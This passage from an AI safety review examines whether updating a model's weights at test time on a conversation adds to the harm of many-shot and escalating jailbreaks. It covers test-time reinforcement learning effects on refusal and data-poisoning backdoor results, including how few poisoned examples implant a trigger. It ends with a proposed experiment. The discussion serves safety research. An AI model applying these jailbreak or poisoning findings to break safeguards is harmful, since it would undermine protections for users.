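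There is more support for the view that an update shifts the model's starting point. The shift appeared without any context, and its size in log-odds was similar in four models with very different frozen rates. But a constant shift would also be the same size in every context, and on Qwen3 8B the shift was much smaller when the context included a transcript. The adapted weights raised the log-odds of best-of-ten success by 2.3 with no transcript, 0.2 with the frozen session's transcript and 0.3 with the updating session's.

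That result appears to count against additivity, though averages over requests can be misleading here. With the conversation in the context, frozen Qwen3 8B complied about three times in four on 67 of the requests and never complied in ten tries on the other 33. When the odds of compliance are already extreme, a sizeable shift in log-odds barely changes the average. Settling whether the effects are additive would require the log-odds for each request.

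The narrowness is a more serious problem for the account. In the persona experiments, the prior was about how the assistant behaves in general, so a shift in it should raise compliance on every topic. The account can fit these results only by assuming a separate prior for each topic, and it then predicts much less.

The experiment shows a limit to the view that a few gradient steps are worse than many examples, because what the steps train on matters more than their number. Eleven steps on a user's requests left Qwen3 8B at 35% in the best of ten without the conversation, whereas five steps on compliant openings brought the models tested by Antonelli and colleagues to about 95%. The shallow-refusal explanation predicts this difference. When the loss covers only requests, no gradient directly raises the probability of a compliant opening, so the first words of the answer change only as a side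 effect.

Updates add little, or weaken the effect, for harmless text and for two of the three kinds of conversation, but not for text that is both harmful and on topic. A many-shot prompt is harmful, and how far it is on topic depends on how closely its examples relate to the final request.

### When the system rewards agreement

Some systems train on their own answers rather than the user's text. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a prompt, the system treats the most common final answer as correct without checking it, and an update makes the model more likely to give that answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error: the model's most common answer may be wrong, or a limited sample may happen to favour a different one.

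In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) ran this procedure on five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They mixed harmful prompts into a set of competition mathematics problems and trained the models for 350 steps. They then tested the models on held-out harmful prompts, so any change they measured had lasted beyond the prompts that caused it.

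They describe the result as amplification of whatever the model already tends to do. The evidence that training amplifies refusal is good. After training, Qwen2.5 1.5B's compliance with one set of harmful prompts fell from 36% to 2%, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 35% to 16%. Only one result supports amplification of compliance. Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 82% of another set before training and 94% after. Two other models also started above 50% on that set, but one fell slightly, from 90% to 88%, and the other did the opposite of what amplification predicts, falling from 74% to zero.

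A possible explanation is that the system counts the last token of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful answers end differently each time. Suppose a model refuses in 17 of 64 answers and complies in the other 47. If the 17 refusals share an ending and no ending appears more than 16 times among the others, refusal wins the vote with about a quarter of the answers. Khattar and colleagues use this to explain why refusals grew more strongly than compliance, and it would also explain the fall from 74% to zero.

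Training on mathematics alone changed compliance with harmful prompts very little, except in Llama 3.2 3B, where it fell sharply. Adding harmless instructions to the training raised compliance in all five models, by 2 to 16 points. These results suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more compliant in general. In the replacement tests, updates on harmless text had no effect on average, but those tests used eleven steps of text prediction rather than 350 steps of rewarded answers.

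Compliance rose most when harmful requests and mathematics problems shared a prompt, so that one reward covered both. Llama 3 8B's compliance on the held-out prompts rose from almost zero to 45%. With a different set of harmful requests in the same format, the effect on that model had faded by the end of training. Mathematics scores also fell whenever training included harmful prompts, in one case from 14% to zero, and some models began to repeat stock phrases regardless of the question. The refusal rates therefore partly reflect models becoming worse at answering any question.

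The direction of the effect depends on what the system trains on. Frozen Llama 3.1 8B resisted 85% of the escalating conversations, and next-token updates made it comply more. A majority reward would more likely have pushed a model that refuses this often towards refusing. In a many-shot prompt, refusals would be the majority while there were few examples, and compliance might become the majority as examples accumulated. Updates could then reduce compliance at low shot counts and increase it at high ones. This is speculation, since nobody has run test-time reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts.

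### The combination nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to give a model a prompt containing hundreds of harmful examples and also update its weights on that prompt. Several papers have similar names or use similar methods.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, describe many-shot jailbreaking as implicit malicious fine-tuning. They show that the internal representation of a harmful request moves steadily towards the region of harmless requests as the number of examples in the prompt rises from 1 to 16. But their derivation starts by assuming what it needs to prove, that the examples produce the same activity as a gradient step on them would. Their main experiments change only the prompt.

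One of their results also fits the theory badly. They add one refusal example to a prompt containing 32 harmful examples. The refusal cuts Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers from 63.5% to 4.2% when it comes at the end of the prompt, but only to 58% when it comes at the start. Their formula adds the refusal's effect to that of the harmful examples, so its position should make no difference.

Chen and colleagues report in-context curves for two of the models that Feng and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots, and Qwen2.5 7B rose from 22% with 32 shots to 39.5% with 256. (Their main table gives 39.5% for 32 shots, so the exact shape of that curve is uncertain.) Llama was more vulnerable to these many-shot prompts, but Qwen2.5 was far more vulnerable to Feng and colleagues' escalating conversations. The studies used different requests and judges, but a model's vulnerability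 to one kind of context seems to be a poor predictor of its vulnerability to another.

*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) uses "test-time update" to mean a change in the prompt, with the weights fixed, so it is not the missing experiment. The closest experiment that combines many examples in the context with training, by Gozeten and colleagues, used harmless tables of data. The model read some examples and trained on others. Training helped most when the context held almost no examples, raising accuracy from 0.20 to 0.45. Likewise, the adapted Qwen3 8B differed most from the original, in log-odds, when the conversation was missing.

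Feng and colleagues' conversations differ from a many-shot prompt in the ways that matter most for the main question. The text they trained on contained requests but no examples of compliance. There were eleven messages, compared with hundreds of demonstrations in the work by Anil and colleagues. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and only one comparison, on a single model, separates the effect of the weights from that of the transcript. All four models kept the whole conversation in view, so the experiment has no bearing on systems with a short attention window, like End-to-End Test-Time Training.

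## Can the in-context curve forecast the harm from updates?

Because the combined experiment is missing, a forecast has to combine the curve from a frozen model with findings from fine-tuning research on harm and training data. Whether the curve is good enough depends on what is being forecast: only whether updates will make a model more harmful, which models and topics they will affect most, or what the compliance rate will be.

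### Direction, ranking and numbers

Predicting the direction of the effect assumes that if reading a text makes a frozen model comply more, training on it will too. Testing this requires comparing matched conversations with and without updates, on many kinds of text. Feng and colleagues' escalating conversations fit the assumption, but the ones that repeated a single harmless instruction do not. The repeated-instruction conversations drew harmful answers from the frozen models on 26% to 40% of requests. Yet, averaged over ten samples, updates cut the rate from 33% to 26% in Llama 3.1 8B and from about 45% to 31% in Gemma 4 E4B. An attack that works well through context can thus work less well when the model also trains on it.

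To predict a ranking, researchers would need both measurements on enough models or topics to calculate a rank correlation. In the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, the four models had the same order of vulnerability with and without updates. This is unsurprising because the frozen and updated copies both read the conversation, and reading it caused most of the harm. The harm added by updates followed a different order, with the best-of-ten rate rising most in Llama and Gemma, the two models that had resisted best when frozen.

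The evidence on topics is a little more encouraging. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites one study in which bad medical or security examples in a prompt made models misaligned 2% to 17% of the time, while insecure code never did. In another study it cites, fine-tuning on medical or security data also had a stronger effect than fine-tuning on code. Medical and security data therefore ranked above code in both settings, but the in-context rates don't predict the rates after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign some models.

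Predicting how much harm an update will cause is much harder. It requires an in-context curve for the frozen model and a rule that converts an update into an equivalent number of shots or a shift in log-odds. Researchers would then have to test the rule on updates they had not used to choose it. No published study appears to have done this.

### How harm grows with training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents, which were designed to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although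 the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the data made little difference.

Fine-tuning gave the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present, and the attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after the trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, regardless of the size of the training set.

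They fitted a formula to the Llama results. With m poisoned examples among n in total,

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides puts it in a form that can be compared with the many-shot power law:

- training: log n · 0.86^m + 0.15
- prompt: C · m^(−α) + K

Both curves fall toward a floor as the number of examples grows. Each poisoned training example removes 14% of the distance to the floor, whereas a power law with α = 0.3 removes 19% each time the number of examples doubles.

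| Examples | Power law in shots (C = 6, α = 0.3, no floor) | Fitted formula, 1,000 training examples in all | Fitted formula, 100,000 in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 19% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 61% | 49% |
| 40 | 14% | 85% | 84% |
| 80 | 20% | 86% | 86% |

The power-law column uses invented values, so only the shapes are comparable, but they differ enough to mislead a forecaster. A power law drawn through the last column's values at 5 and 10 examples would predict 53% at 40 examples, while the formula gives 84%.

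Souly and colleagues found the formula by automated search and warn that slightly different data could produce another one. The formula also describes average success rates, while Anil and colleagues averaged the log-likelihoods of particular answers. Souly and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of harmful answers to questions with the trigger and refusals of harmful questions without it, so the model had to learn to comply only when the trigger was present. That is probably harder than dropping refusals altogether, which Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 Turbo to do with only ten harmful question-answer pairs.

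Model size affects how fast harm grows, but not in a consistent direction, so a forecaster could not safely rank models by size alone. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, just as larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from their prompts. But larger models in the Gemma 2 series were probably less susceptible. Arora and colleagues' larger toy models needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved, and the two largest models that Antonelli and colleagues tested locally resisted longest.

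Harm doesn't always grow smoothly either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in alignment stayed near zero for eight steps of 128 examples each, about 1,000 in total, and then grew sharply. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 in one run and step 12 in another that differed only in its random seed. Only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs. These results concern how bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions, and compliance with harmful requests may change more evenly. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), the safety of Qwen2.5 7B fell steadily during repeated passes over mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. Still, any forecast based on small updates would miss a threshold like DeepSeek-V3.1's.

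### What a count of examples leaves out

The horizontal axis of the many-shot curve is the number of examples in the context. An update on the same examples can have a large or small effect depending on how the system trains on them, so the number of examples is not enough to measure the strength of the update.

The harm from training on a given number of examples depends on settings such as the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. If the harm depended only on the number of examples multiplied by the learning rate, the number needed would have risen to 320. So there is no easy way to correct the forecast even for this one setting.

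The number of steps matters separately from the number of examples. A system that averages the loss over a batch takes a step of about the same size whether the batch contains five compliant answers or fifty. Consistent with this, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed more of them into each batch, and they suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps to learn the behaviour. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, four steps on fully poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate. End-to-End Test-Time Training takes a step every 1,024 tokens, so 256 shots produce 50 steps if each shot is 200 tokens long, but only 12 if each is 50 tokens long.

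Repeated passes over the same examples widen the gap between the in-context curve and the harm from updates. Antonelli and colleagues got far more compliance from Llama 3 8B with five steps on one pair than with one step on five pairs. A frozen model has no equivalent of repeated passes, except perhaps a prompt that repeats its examples.

The choice of loss can reverse which model is affected more. In a further experiment, Antonelli and colleagues trained each model only on the opening of a compliant reply to the request under test. Two steps of this training brought Qwen3 32B to 80%, compared with 8% after two steps on five pairs about other requests. Llama 3 8B, with all its weights updated, reached 32% when trained on the opening and 94% when trained on the five pairs.

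Examples also differ in how much they contribute. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing a fifth of the harmful training examples could lower a model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which fifth. Models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but the most influential ones differed between model families and sizes. A dose measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another, even with identical text and settings.

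How far an update lowers the loss might be a better measure of its dose. The many-shot curve already plots the negative log-likelihood of compliant answers, so researchers could compare a prompt with an update by measuring how much each reduces it on answers that appear in neither. The fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support. In most of their runs, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. But in one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code before any misalignment appeared, so much of the fall in its loss presumably came before the harm. Matching a prompt and an update by loss would be fairer than matching them by number of examples, but they still might not be equally harmful.

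### Four shapes for the curve after an update

Researchers could measure the many-shot curve, update the model once, freeze it again and measure a second curve. The views about updates imply different changes from the first curve to the second.

If an update works like a second reading of the context, it counts as extra shots and shifts the curve sideways, so the updated model at 10 shots behaves like the original at 10 plus some fixed number. If the update instead changes the intercept, the log-odds of complying rise by the same amount at every number of shots, including zero.

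If training changed the exponent but had no effect at zero shots, it would have made the model respond more strongly to examples in its context. This could happen if the update's effect depended on the many-shot format, as inoculation experiments suggest, or if the update mostly taught the model to follow its context. If the update only stores what the model can already read in its context, a model with full attention will show no change.

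If a few gradient steps do more harm than many examples in context, the updated model's curve would also start higher, so high that adding shots would hardly matter. There would be little curve left to fit, as with several of the models that Antonelli and colleagues trained on five pairs, and the frozen model's curve would not show how far the update had moved the model.

The difference between a sideways shift and a higher intercept is easiest to see in the log-odds model that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona questions. Take the invented frozen model from earlier, with log-odds of complying of −6 + 0.75 · √N after N shots. Put 64 shots in its prompt and train it on the same 64. Suppose that training on them has exactly the same effect, by itself, as reading them. If the two sources pool, the model behaves as if it had read 128 shots:

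−6 + 0.75 · √128 = 2.5, which is 92% compliance

If they add as separate evidence, each contributes 0.75 · √64 = 6:

−6 + 6 + 6 = 6, which is 99.8% compliance

Later examples count for less than earlier ones in this model. Pooling applies this discount across all 128 examples, so the second 64 add only 2.5. If the evidence is separate, the discount restarts for the update. The pooled model still refuses about one request in 13, compared with about one in 400 when the evidence is separate.

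Theory doesn't settle whether to pool the effects of training and context or treat them separately. In the toy Transformers studied by Wurgaft and colleagues, training changes the weight a network gives to each general strategy, while the context updates the predictions within each strategy, which is a reason to treat them separately. The data from Feng and colleagues look more like pooling, since Qwen3 8B's adapted weights added much less to the log-odds when the model could read a transcript. But averaging over very different requests could produce the same pattern.

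Here are all four shapes for the same frozen model:

| Change after the update | 0 shots | 16 shots | 64 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50% |
| Sideways shift by 64 shots | 50% | 67% | 92% |
| Log-odds higher by 6 everywhere | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Exponent on N raised from 1/2 to 2/3 | 0.25% | 22% | 99.8% |

At some prompt lengths, some of these give the same rate. The sideways shift and the higher intercept match at zero shots, and the higher intercept and the larger exponent match at 64. At 16 shots, all four rates differ. But in a real test nobody would know the size of the change beforehand, so a rate measured at one length could fit more than one shape.

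### A test with mild behaviours

Researchers can run this test without any dangerous text. Bigelow and colleagues used sets of persona statements, and the model answers yes or no when asked if it would say each one. Some of the personas are harmless, such as an interest in music, and others, such as moral nihilism, are only mildly undesirable. Each set has 1,000 statements, and the persona's answer is yes for half of them, so a model that only learned to say yes would gain nothing on average. Researchers can also compute the log-odds from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", without a grader.

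Researchers would first measure the in-context curve with the model's weights frozen, at zero shots and at several lengths up to 128, using many random selections of examples. They would set aside the longest prompts to check that the fitted formula extrapolates. Arora and colleagues found that many models get worse near the end of their context window, and used only the first 90% of it. The fit should use log-odds, because a shift in the prior can look like a change of exponent on power-law axes.

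Then the researchers would compare four arms at each length:

| Arm | Examples in context | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | Persona answers | None |
| Update only | None | On persona answers |
| Both | Persona answers | On persona answers |
| Neutral update | Persona answers, or none | On neutral text of equal length |

The neutral arm controls for the fact that training on harmless text can weaken refusals too. Guo and colleagues found that reducing the conflict between the training data's gradients and safety lessened the damage but did not prevent it. Good neutral text would keep the yes-or-no format and replace the persona statements with plain facts, so that the comparison also removes any effect of learning the format. Feng and colleagues similarly matched each harmless message in one of their controls to the length of the message it replaced.

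The update-only arm shows how many shots have the same effect as the update. Suppose the update raises the invented model's log-odds from −6 to −4.5 with no examples in context. On the frozen curve, four shots have the same effect. If the update and the shots pool, 64 shots plus the update should act like 68 shots and give 55% compliance. If their effects add separately, the log-odds should be 1.5 higher than with 64 shots alone, giving 82% compliance. A small update separates these predictions much better than a large one, which pushes both towards 100%. Researchers could use the zero-shot result to set the conversion, then predict compliance at every other shot count before looking at the results.

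Researchers should repeat the test with different numbers of steps and learning rates, since a rule that holds for one setting may fail for another. They should also compute the update both with the earlier examples in context and on each example alone, since gradients may weaken in context as steering vectors did.

Testing the effect of model size requires at least two model families with several sizes each, because a single family could be an exception, like Gemma 2. Each condition also needs several random seeds. With only one seed, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* would have reported misalignment in some models that showed no significant effect in a second run.

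Overtraining can also break a model, and a yes-or-no format can hide the damage. Even when the model puts almost all its probability on another word, the ratio between yes and no may look like a strong persona. Researchers should set a minimum for the combined probability of the two words, exclude answers below it and report how many they excluded from each arm. Otherwise, a curve that bends downwards after many steps would be impossible to interpret.

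The analysis should compare log-odds for each statement before averaging. If the update adds the same amount at 0, 16 and 64 shots, the update and the prompt contribute evidence separately. If the update adds less as the prompt gets longer, by the amount the frozen model's curve predicts, their evidence pools, and the remaining effects can be calculated from the curve and one measured update. If the update adds nothing at zero shots but more as the prompt gets longer, that would suggest a changed exponent, and testing only with bare questions would miss it.

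A forecast that works for persona statements might still fail for harmful requests. The Bayesian law that Arora and colleagues fitted was much more accurate on personality questions than on harmful requests. Refusals may also depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, which a one-word reply can't test. An intermediate step would be to test a mild behaviour that takes full sentences, such as answering rudely, with the same four arms and a check for broken text. Models with a short attention window would also need to be compared with a full-attention version of the same model, to show how much of the many-shot effect the weights preserve after the examples have left the window.
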